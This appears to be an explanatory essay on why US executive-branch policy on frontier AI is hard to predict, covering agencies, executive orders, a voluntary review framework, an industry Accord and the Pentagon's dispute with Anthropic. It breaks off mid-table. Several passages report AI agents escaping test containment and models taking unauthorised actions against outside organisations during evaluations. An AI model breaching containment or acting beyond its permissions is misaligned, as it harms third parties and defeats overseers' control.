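# Why US executive-branch policy on frontier AI is hard to predict

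## Who makes AI policy in the US government, and with what powers

Frontier models are the most capable general AI models at a given time. In the United States, the rules for them come mostly from the executive branch, meaning the president, the White House offices, and the departments and agencies that carry out the law. Congress has drafted bills on the subject but has passed none that sets requirements developers must meet before releasing such a model. Only a few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, build frontier models, so one government decision can affect much of the industry at once.

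Two decisions from June 2026 show why US policy on frontier AI is hard to predict. On 2 June, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It provided for a voluntary review in which a developer could give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to withhold two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all foreign nationals, and Anthropic switched both off for every customer, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

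The two decisions do not contradict each other in law. Trump's order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing one. But that clause limits only what the section itself authorises, and a standard clause near the end preserves any authority a department already has by law. Commerce already had authority over exports. A careful lawyer could have pointed this out on 2 June, but could not have told from the order whether the government would use that authority, against whom, or how soon. For the purposes of this subject, policy is unpredictable when an informed outsider cannot forecast what the government will require or forbid.

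### The bodies and their powers

About a dozen government bodies help make AI policy, and their powers differ widely. The table lists each one's standing legal power and, where relevant, the role Trump gave it in the June order.

| Body | Legal power | What it can do to a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| President | Executive power under the Constitution, plus powers that Congress has delegated, such as those over trade in a national emergency | Tell agencies to use their powers or hold them back; sign and revoke executive orders. A new duty on companies needs a statute behind it |
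| White House chief of staff | None in statute | Nothing directly; has a large say in what reaches the president |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) | Congress created it in 1976 to advise the president | Nothing directly; its director, the president's science adviser, advises on which models the review should cover |
| Commerce: Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Forbid a company to supply a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals without a licence, by general rule or by a letter to that company alone |
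| Commerce: the testing centre CAISI, since autumn 2026 CAISSI | None to compel; works through voluntary agreements | Test the models that developers choose to submit; write guidelines |
| Treasury | Chairs the committee that reviews foreign investment; under the June order, runs a clearing house for software flaws | Hold up a foreign investor's stake in a developer; invite developers to share what they know about flaws |
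| Pentagon (officially also the Department of War) | Military procurement | Write conditions into contracts, or stop buying |
| National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon | Protects classified and military systems | Decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model", a label that leads only to voluntary review |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Issues binding directives to civilian agencies | Nothing directly; can order agencies to secure or remove a product |
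| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914, against unfair competition and deceptive practices | Demand documents, sue, and seek court orders |
| Director of national intelligence | Oversees the intelligence agencies under a 2004 law | Nothing directly; shapes the government's view of the threat |

Very few of these bodies can stop a company from releasing a model. BIS can if the release reaches foreigners, as almost any release does. The FTC can act mostly after the fact. For example, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, began investigating the developers Anthropic and OpenAI, along with METR, a non-profit research group, after AI agents being tested broke out of the closed systems meant to contain them (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). The Pentagon has leverage only over companies that want its business.

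Trump's June order put Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of designing the review. They were to consult Commerce through its standards institute, NIST, and the order did not mention BIS. The May draft had not even included the Commerce secretary in the chain of consultation, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. Yet by October Commerce was managing the model reviews, which had already covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, as Curi (2026) found in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*. Anyone who had relied on the order's text to decide which offices to approach would have chosen the wrong ones.

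The testing centre inside NIST has been even less settled. It began under President Joe Biden as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and Carvao (2025) noted that its emphasis shifted along with its name, from safety to secure innovation. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's primary point of contact in government, working through voluntary agreements and unclassified evaluations. No statute fixes its name, duties or place in government, though a text that the House Science Committee (2026) prepared in June would create a similar centre by law. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, its officials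 had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although they are formally part of Commerce.

In the White House, too, rank and influence are only loosely connected to law. Chief of staff Susie Wiles has no statutory power over AI, but Curi reported that she and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked behind the scenes for some oversight. Since October, the new White House task force on AI has reported to Trump and Wiles.

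### How hard each instrument is to reverse

How long a policy lasts depends on who has to agree to change it. The instruments below are listed from hardest to easiest to reverse.

1. A statute. Both houses of Congress must vote to repeal it and the president must sign, unless two-thirds of each house override a veto.
2. A formal rule. An agency normally publishes a draft, takes comments and defends its final choice in court if someone sues, and it has to go through the same steps to repeal the rule. Congress exempted export controls from most of this. BIS issued a rule on exports of AI chips and model weights in January 2025 and announced in May that it would drop it, two days before companies had to comply.
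3. An executive order. This is a directive from the president to officials in the executive branch, as Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission* explains, so it binds those officials and not companies. A signature undoes it. Biden's 2023 order on AI lasted less than fifteen months.
4. A directive to one company. The office that sent the letter can amend or withdraw it, with no draft and no comment period.
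5. A voluntary agreement. Either side can walk away. The Accord, a safety agreement that the White House reached with frontier AI companies in September 2026, has no penalties. Trump called it "self-policing and morally binding", according to The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026).
6. A public remark. When Vice President JD Vance spoke in September of the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, in remarks that Robles (2026) covered in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, nobody acquired a right or a duty.

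This list would be in a quite different order if it ranked actions by immediate force. The letter to Anthropic, which is fourth, took two models offline, while the executive order issued ten days earlier, which is third, didn't oblige developers to do anything. A government that works mainly through letters, contracts and voluntary reviews, as the US government does in 2026, therefore keeps a good deal of power over companies while giving up very little of its freedom to change course. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* reports that the administration steers the industry case by case, outside formal rulemaking and with few published standards. Alondra Nelson, quoted in Just Security, called the approach "not the absence of AI regulation but its rearrangement".

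The top place on the list is empty because Congress had passed no binding law on frontier AI by early December 2026. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by 17 September, but none had reached the House floor. One of them would require developers of advanced AI to be open about their work, report incidents and submit to outside audits. There is no sign that Congress moved faster once the autumn election campaign began. On 3 December, the administration and the companies set deadlines for safety controls under the Accord, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still describes as nonbinding. Congress has legislated on a related issue with the Take It Down Act of 2025, which requires online platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated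 ones. The binding American statutes on frontier models are state laws, such as California's transparency act of 2025, and the White House has spent much of its effort trying to override state rules.

### Fragmentation, inconsistency and unpredictability

Having a dozen bodies involved in a policy does not by itself make it unpredictable. A company that launches a camera satellite from the United States needs a launch licence from the Federal Aviation Administration, radio frequencies from the Federal Communications Commission and an imaging licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. This is institutional fragmentation, meaning that several bodies divide the authority over one subject and none of them can settle it alone. Dealing with several agencies is a nuisance, but the company can plan years ahead because the rules are public and change slowly.

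Policy can also be hard to predict when one official controls it, if that official keeps changing course. On 2 April 2025 Trump announced steep new tariffs on most of the world, and on 9 April he suspended many of them for 90 days. Authority was already concentrated in him, so merging agencies would not have made the suspension easier to predict.

Policy can be inconsistent without being unpredictable. Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order reversed federal policy, but it was expected because the 2024 Republican platform had promised it. The June directive was both inconsistent and unexpected, and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called it "baffling". Just Security explains that the administration cut off even close allies from Anthropic's models while it was loosening controls on advanced chips for China. A consistent policy can also be impossible to forecast if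 outsiders cannot see it. The White House finalised its framework for voluntary testing in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

In June 2026, policy appeared both fragmented and unpredictable, since several bodies each controlled part of it and it changed course within ten days. It is hard to tell which of the two problems caused the harm. If one office acted without the knowledge of the people who had just written the order, divided authority was to blame, and putting one office in charge would help. If the top officials changed their minds, a single AI agency would have sent the same letter, and only rules binding those officials would have made a difference.

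### Timeline, October 2023 to December 2026

Apart from the export rule that BIS abandoned, every federal policy on this list was an executive order, a memorandum, or something easier to reverse. The entries from Congress are all drafts and bills.

- 30 October 2023: Biden signs an order on safe and trustworthy AI, under which Commerce is to collect developers' safety-test results.
- 20–23 January 2025: Trump revokes Biden's order and signs Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI.
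- 13 May 2025: BIS announces that it will rescind the January rule on exports of AI chips and model weights.
- 3 June 2025: Commerce turns the AI Safety Institute into CAISI.
- 23 July 2025: Trump signs orders on data-centre permits and AI exports, both of which feature on the government site *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*.
- 24 November 2025: Trump launches the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to use AI in science.
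- December 2025: Trump signs an order against the patchwork of state AI laws, which the Federal Register published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).
- March 2026: Trump releases a national cyber strategy, one of the steps listed in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).
- May 2026: Trump postpones the order on frontier models, drafts of which had asked for 90 days of early access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).
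- 2 June 2026: Trump signs the order with 30 days instead, and gives agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework.
- 4 June 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have a bipartisan draft that would override state AI laws for three years, in the account of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
- 5 June 2026: The White House releases a memorandum, NSPM-11, intended to stop suppliers from disabling AI systems on which the military and intelligence agencies depend.
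- 12 June 2026: Commerce issues its export control directive to Anthropic.
- 22 June 2026: The House Science Committee prepares its text for a statutory testing centre.
- August 2026: The White House finalises the voluntary testing framework without publishing it.
- 29 September 2026: Trump orders agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence", a change announced in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), and six companies sign the Accord.
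- 4 October 2026: Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI.
- 15 October 2026: The task force has adopted its charter, Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.
- 8 November 2026: The Associated Press reports that CAISSI officials are answering informally to the White House.
- 3 December 2026: The task force and the companies set their first deadlines under the Accord, including one at the end of the month for hiring outside safety auditors.

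There are four main explanations for this record, and more than one can be true. The first is that AI changes so fast that a sensible government has to keep revising its rules. Scott Kupor, a co-leader of the task force, made a similar argument when he told Curi that rigid legislation could become obsolete at once. The second is that agencies with different missions push for different policies, and none of them has the authority to settle the disagreement. The third is that the president can sign, delay or reverse most of these measures alone. The fourth is that AI companies lobby for the rules that suit them, so policy changes with whoever has influence at the White House.

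## The case that policy shifts because AI does

The administration's own explanation is that its policy moved because the technology did. Scott Kupor made this case to Curi in October 2026, days after Trump had named him one of the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force. Kupor runs the federal government's personnel office and was previously managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, according to Mathews (2025), in *He left Andreessen Horowitz to help Trump downsize the government*. He gave the argument in pieces, as people do in interviews. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

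1. Nobody knows enough about what frontier models will soon be able to do to write detailed rules for them. In Kupor's view the worst mistake would be to "assume a static set of knowledge" and regulate on that basis.
2. Rules written that way would be obsolete almost at once, or would do damage that their authors had not foreseen.
3. The damage would be serious, because the United States has to stay ahead of its rivals in AI.
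4. Companies face other restraints in the meantime. Kupor and other officials believe that outside audits and direct reports to company boards have consequences under securities law as severe as those of ordinary government oversight.

So the government should impose few legal requirements, watch closely and adjust as it learns. On this view, frequent policy changes are a sign that the method is working.

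Kupor is right about the ignorance. Biden's 2023 order required developers to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a proxy for dangerous abilities that nobody could yet measure well. Developers keep getting more ability out of the same amount of computing, so a fixed compute threshold misses more dangerous models every year.

Kupor's argument is a good reason to keep technical details out of a statute, but a poor reason to have no statute, because Congress can fix the procedure in law and leave the numbers open. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency has to review its limits on common pollutants at least every five years, and it has tightened the limit on fine particles several times without a new law. This is an example of adaptive regulation, in which a regulator commits in advance to revisit a rule, either on a schedule or when some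 measurable thing happens. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal could work this way, because a duty to submit a model for review doesn't become obsolete when models improve. According to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would make the Energy Department set up a programme of mandatory reviews for advanced AI systems.

The argument depends heavily on its claim about securities law, which probably can't support it. If a company tells investors that its models pass independent audits while its board withholds a damning audit report, investors can sue for fraud. But securities law protects investors against deception and does little for anyone else. A company that discloses that its model could help criminals break into hospitals has told its investors the truth, and the hospitals gain nothing from the disclosure rules.

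### From hands-off to pre-release review

In early 2025 the administration's policy was to keep out of developers' way. Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would be won "by building" and not "by hand-wringing about safety". That stance lasted more than a year. The defenders say it ended because of Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and withheld from the public because of its abilities in computer security. Models of this class find software flaws very quickly and precisely, which helps both the people who patch software and the people who attack it.

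Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported in early May that Mythos was the first model to cause panic in Washington, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already matched it, and that Chinese developers were racing to catch up. GPT-5.5 mattered as much as Mythos because the government could have handled one cautious company with a few private meetings, but it needed a more general approach once several companies had, or soon would have, the same ability.

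Several policies then changed within weeks. The White House was preparing guidance that would let agencies use Anthropic's new models, although the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" only two months earlier. The Commerce Department announced agreements for CAISI, which is part of the department, to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI already had similar agreements, which gave the government access to major new models before and after release. *US to evaluate upcoming models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, attributes the shift to a "dawning reality" that models had become powerful enough to pose an immediate threat to national security.

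The timing is good evidence for this view. The government opposed regulation on principle for fifteen months, then dropped part of that position soon after AI gained a new ability. Lobbying or a change of mood might also have caused the reversal, but neither explains as well why it came that spring or why it focused on computer security.

Mythos forced the White House to act, but it explains much less about the form of the new policy. In May, officials were considering a formal government review of new models, and some wanted a system that would give the government first access to models without the power to block them. Either would have been a sensible response to the same facts, so the form depended on what people in the White House chose.

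The reversal of January 2025 fits the theory worse. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that some tasks in Trump's June order resemble tasks in the Biden order that he had revoked. No change in AI in January 2025 had made testing less useful. A defender can reply that models were not yet dangerous enough to justify Biden's rules, and that Trump kept the testing centre, so the government still had a way to learn what models could do. Those points have some force, but if the reason for staying flexible is that nobody can predict how AI will develop, it is odd to begin by revoking a requirement that developers report what they find.

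### The terms of the June order

Trump's order of 2 June, as printed in the Federal Register, sets up a voluntary process. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides in consultation with other officials, using a classified process that measures advanced cyber capabilities. If the model counts, a review of up to 30 days can begin, and the government and the developer together select the trusted partners who will get the model early. The review period comes before the model's release to those partners, which may come before its public release.

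The rest of the order mostly aims to give defenders a head start. Trump gave Treasury 30 days to form a clearing house that would check software flaws and coordinate patches. He also gave CISA 30 days to help agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get better tools, including covered models where appropriate. He told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called the order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry" in a remark to the New York Times, quoted in IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

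The order has one strength as adaptive policy. It bases coverage on what a model can do rather than how much computing went into it, and it directs agencies to "develop and maintain" the benchmark, so they can move the threshold as models improve without going back to the president. This is a better design than the Biden threshold, and Kupor could fairly cite it.

But the order can adjust only to changes in cyber capabilities, because those are all the benchmark measures. A model that gave dangerous help with biology but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. The order sets no date for reviewing the arrangement, and it doesn't cover what happens after the 30 days end. Developers have no duty to hold back a model that alarms the reviewers. They also have no assurance that other offices will leave a model alone once it passes, which mattered when Commerce sent its directive ten days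 later. The Congressional Research Service adds that the scheme would have gaps if big developers stayed out or if 30 days proved too short to find the risks. It also notes that Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearing house in its 2027 budget.

### The August framework

An official said the agencies had met their deadline for turning these steps into a working framework, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to The Next Web. On 4 August, White House staff briefed a group of companies on the resulting framework. Outsiders know about its contents only from people who attended or heard about those meetings.

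Those people told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed-source models, whose developers don't release the underlying files, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the model must be kept in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and only limited access for employees. Officials from various parts of the administration take part. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, adds that officials asked for models as close to launch as possible, and reads the limits on employees as covering the developer's own staff. If that reading is right, the framework addresses a risk that many earlier proposals missed, which is that a company can do harm with a powerful model it uses internally but has not released.

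The framework leaves out open models, whose files anyone can download and run. Officials may have thought that a review would burden American companies that publish their models and do nothing about Chinese ones, since Alibaba and DeepSeek would be unlikely to volunteer. Excluding open models for that reason would be defensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that policy simply follows capability. A model that finds software flaws is as dangerous in an open release as in a closed one, and probably more so, because nobody can recall it. Nolan found that even companies working with open models did not know whether they could submit one.

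Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took part anyway. Voluntary review can work with a handful of companies, at least as long as they want the government's goodwill.

### The Accord and its deadlines

The danger changed over the summer. In April, the worry was what criminals or foreign governments might do with a model like Mythos. By August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had breached other organisations' systems during safety tests. Nolan reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in its July evaluations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards for the tests, so the count is weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use. Still, models were acting against outsiders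 in ways their testers had not intended, and a 30-day look at their hacking skills was not designed to address that risk.

The Accord of 29 September, formally the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), comes closer to dealing with it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, promised four layers of protection: technical controls on their models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The agreement leaves room for later federal legislation, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

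The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force and the six companies agreed on them, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
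| 31 December 2026 | Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt basic in-house standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check whether it is keeping to the Accord |

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement saying the controls are to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This responds directly to the summer's incidents. At the same meeting, participants discussed AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography and repeated the government's view that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The subjects discussed in December had barely come up in June, which is the best support in the record for the idea that officials were learning.

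The commitments require less than the table suggests. A company has to hire an auditor by December 31, but Stan found no date by which the auditor must finish anything. The board meeting is only an aim. The White House statement also refers to monitoring models around "critical areas", but nobody has fully defined those areas, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site. All five deadlines are calendar dates that don't depend on what models can do, so a sudden jump in ability in January would not change the commitments until the parties met again.

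### Outside audits and an industry-run regulator

People who accept Kupor's argument tend to want remedies that a few officials and executives can change quickly. Voluntary review and outside audits already exist, at least on paper. The next step could be an industry body that writes its own standards. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the task force, may let leading companies set up such a body for safety and security.

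The obvious American model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that polices stockbrokers and is funded by its members. It writes detailed rules, examines firms, and can fine brokers or bar them from the business. It also revises its rules often, without needing a vote in Congress. In that respect it fits Kupor's argument, because specialists close to the industry adjust the details as the industry changes.

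But FINRA also depends on statute. Federal law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to join, which makes expulsion a serious penalty. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA, which generally has to submit its rule changes to the commission to be published for comment. Without those features, FINRA would be a trade association with a code of conduct. An AI version that rested on the Accord alone would have no power over a company that resigned or never joined. Anyone who wants a FINRA for AI therefore needs Congress to act first, even though much of the idea's appeal was avoiding that step.

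Some of the president's allies object to going even this far. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was Trump's first AI czar, led attempts to stop the June order, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Curi lists him and Emil Michael of the Pentagon among those who worry that new regulation could slow development and reduce competition. The White House's proposed national policy framework is similarly wary of new institutions. Its entry in the policy database AGORA, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), describes it as promoting innovation "without new regulatory bodies". Opponents of regulation in other industries have long argued that a new regulator burdens small companies much more than large ones and seldom shrinks once it exists.

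This objection applies especially to a FINRA for AI, since the companies best placed to run it would also gain most from keeping others out. It doesn't apply to every form of outside checking. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the Pentagon assign model assessments to research centres the government already funds, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on funding from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Kupor himself suggested that the task force might end up dividing AI regulation among existing agencies. That would also avoid creating a new body, but a company that wants a single answer wouldn't get one.

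### Triggers that outsiders cannot see

Under adaptive regulation, the regulator normally tells people beforehand what will make the rules change, which US policy on frontier AI does not do. When the Environmental Protection Agency reviews an air-quality limit, it publishes the evidence and a proposal before it decides. The Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI medical devices agree on a plan for future modifications, and a company that stays within the plan doesn't need new approval for each update. In both cases, a careful outsider can roughly predict how the rules will change.

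In August, the White House told companies that it had no plan to publish the framework, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would get the details. The framework was still secret in September, and a month later the Federation of American Scientists was still asking the government to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, because none were public.

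There are decent security reasons for keeping part of the scheme secret. A benchmark for hacking ability is to some extent a list of the attacks the government fears most, and the results could show an adversary which model to steal. A developer who knew the exact threshold might also tune a model to land just below it. The White House had already acted on such concerns in June, when it cited national security in telling CAISI to stop releasing public reports on its evaluations (Mahasenan, 2026, *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns*).

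These reasons apply to the tests and the threshold but not to the framework as a whole, which the June order does not classify. When Axios raised this difference (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026), an official replied that being unclassified was no reason for the White House to "broadcast" things to everyone. The official was expressing a preference and gave no security reason. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, makes a sensible distinction. It accepts secrecy for details that could help someone mount an attack, but finds no justification for hiding the definitions of "covered model" and "state of the art" or the criteria reviewers apply.

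Secrecy also undermines the scheme's purpose. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports a worry in the industry that companies outside the August briefing may never volunteer, because they don't know enough about what they would be volunteering for. The government would then learn mainly about the models of the few companies it already talks to. The task force did take a step the other way in October. Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026) reports that it commissioned a report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and asked Michael to set up a way of reporting incidents. Both would give officials information to respond to. Whether outsiders could use them to anticipate the next rule depends on how much the task force publishes.

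The pace of AI progress therefore explains much of the change in policy since April 2026, but rather little of why that change is hard to predict. If the government had published even a rough rule, such as a 30-day review for any model able to break into a well-defended network, developers could have used news about AI to predict policy and plan around it. Instead, the director of the NSA both helps to set the threshold and decides which models cross it, with no outside check. If he lowered it next week, a developer outside the process might find out only when its own model was covered.

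## The case that divided agencies are to blame

The June order gives no one the authority to decide if the government's testers and a developer still disagree about a model's dangers when the review ends. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), an analysis from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, calls what would happen then "anybody's guess." People who blame fragmentation start from gaps like this. They think policy is hard to predict because it results from disputes among offices that no one below the president can settle and outsiders rarely see.

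The classic statement of this idea is *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis by the political scientist Graham Allison. Allison argued that we misread governments when we explain what they do as if one person had chosen it. Officials have different duties, notice different parts of a problem and bargain with one another, and the result may be something that none of them wanted. In October 1962, for example, intelligence officials agreed to send a U-2 spy plane over western Cuba, but ten days passed before one brought back the photographs that revealed the missiles. According to Allison, the Air Force and the CIA spent part of that time arguing over whose pilot should fly. The Air Force had a sensible reason to want its own pilot, since a captured officer in uniform would embarrass the country less than a captured spy, and so did the CIA, whose planes were better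 at evading missiles.

Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi (2012), two law professors, applied a similar idea to regulation in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*. Regulatory space is shared when several agencies have overlapping or closely connected duties. Congress often assigns duties this way, sometimes by accident and sometimes because it doesn't want to trust one agency with everything. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency regulates cars' exhaust emissions and the Department of Transportation regulates their fuel economy, but burning less fuel is the main way to emit less carbon dioxide. In 2010 the two agencies issued a joint rule so that carmakers could design one fleet to satisfy both.

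Agencies can want different things from the same frontier model. If a new model is very good at finding software flaws, CISA wants hospitals and water companies to have it early so that they can patch their systems. The NSA defends American networks but also breaks into foreign ones, so it may prefer that some flaws stay unpatched. BIS wants to keep the model away from China, while other officials at Commerce want American companies to sell AI abroad. All of them are doing their jobs, and most have some power or influence over the model. They have not agreed on who should settle their disputes, so the outcome can depend on who acts first.

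Divided authority over frontier models is in one respect worse than what Freeman and Rossi described. The agencies they described mostly had duties set by statute, so a lawyer could at least identify the overlaps. For frontier models, the president or a cabinet secretary sets most of the boundaries between agencies and can change them at any time. An office that wants more control over AI therefore has a reason to act before anyone tells it not to.

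### Commerce and OSTP

On 1 and 2 September 2026, the United States hosted a G20 meeting on innovation in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, where US officials presented the American approach to AI as a model for other countries. Behind the scenes, Commerce and OSTP were competing for influence over that approach, according to *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, led the first day and spoke by video with Elon Musk and two other technology leaders. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick led the second day and made a point of saying he had invited people "only in person".

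One of Curi's sources said Musk would have come if the two offices had coordinated better. Another said he had always preferred video. Kratsios also brought up data centres with Musk, although officials had reportedly planned to avoid the subject because it had become an issue in the autumn elections. A White House spokesperson called the story of a rivalry "fake news", and Kratsios told reporters, "We're one team".

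This is weak evidence on its own. The sources are anonymous and contradict each other, and a quarrel over a conference programme may not involve any disagreement about policy. But the two offices have a structural reason to compete. Commerce controls BIS and the testing centre. OSTP is closer to the president but has no regulatory powers, and one source dismissed its staff as "thinkers". Kratsios needs Commerce's powers if he wants to do more than advise, and Lutnick can't use them for long without the White House's support.

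Better evidence came in October. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a story from the news site The Information that the administration was planning to move three senior officials from CAISSI, the testing centre, to the White House. About six weeks after the White House had dismissed talk of a rift, a White House official gave "coordination problems" with Commerce as a reason for the move. A senior Commerce official said instead that six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the centre.

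### Who tests models, and who can act on the results

The division of testing duties does more harm than the rivalry because it affects companies directly. CISA, Treasury and the NSA design the classified tests, but Commerce has the testing centre and, through BIS, the power to block foreigners' access to a model. A developer could therefore pass every test the three agencies devise and still have its model restricted by BIS. The Brennan Center points out that BIS used this power in June, before the three agencies could have started testing. It also doubts that Treasury, which understands threats to banks, has the expertise to lead a government-wide response to AI.

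CAISI has had trouble working out whom it answers to. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carries the Associated Press story of 8 November, cites two former officials as saying that the centre's staff were reporting informally to the White House. The White House didn't respond to specific questions about the centre. The centre also had no permanent leader. Commerce had hired a director in April and fired him within days, his successor had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, its parent institute, was filling in. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

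Critics of this arrangement fear that White House staff could soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Its defenders think that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both may well be right, but the arrangement makes policy harder to predict because it is informal. If Congress or the president openly moved the centre to the White House, a company would at least know whom it was dealing with. As things stand, a developer that hands over an unreleased model can't be sure whether the results will stay with NIST's scientists, go to the export-control officials in the same department, or reach someone in the White House who has no written role in the process.

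### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The most damaging example began as a contract negotiation. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That autumn the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform and asked Anthropic to allow it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions, those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

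Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave practical reasons as well as moral ones. He thought Claude wasn't reliable enough to make lethal decisions without a human, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth held that no supplier should have a veto over lawful military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael set out a more specific departmental worry in a memorandum. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the worry was that Anthropic could alter Claude's weights and safeguards, and that one of its executives had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael took this as a sign that the company might make its software stop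 working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept, but Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced he was designating the company a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from defence work because its products might expose the military to spying or sabotage. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including non-military business.

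The Pentagon relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge their use in two different courts, which disagreed about much of what had happened.

| | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
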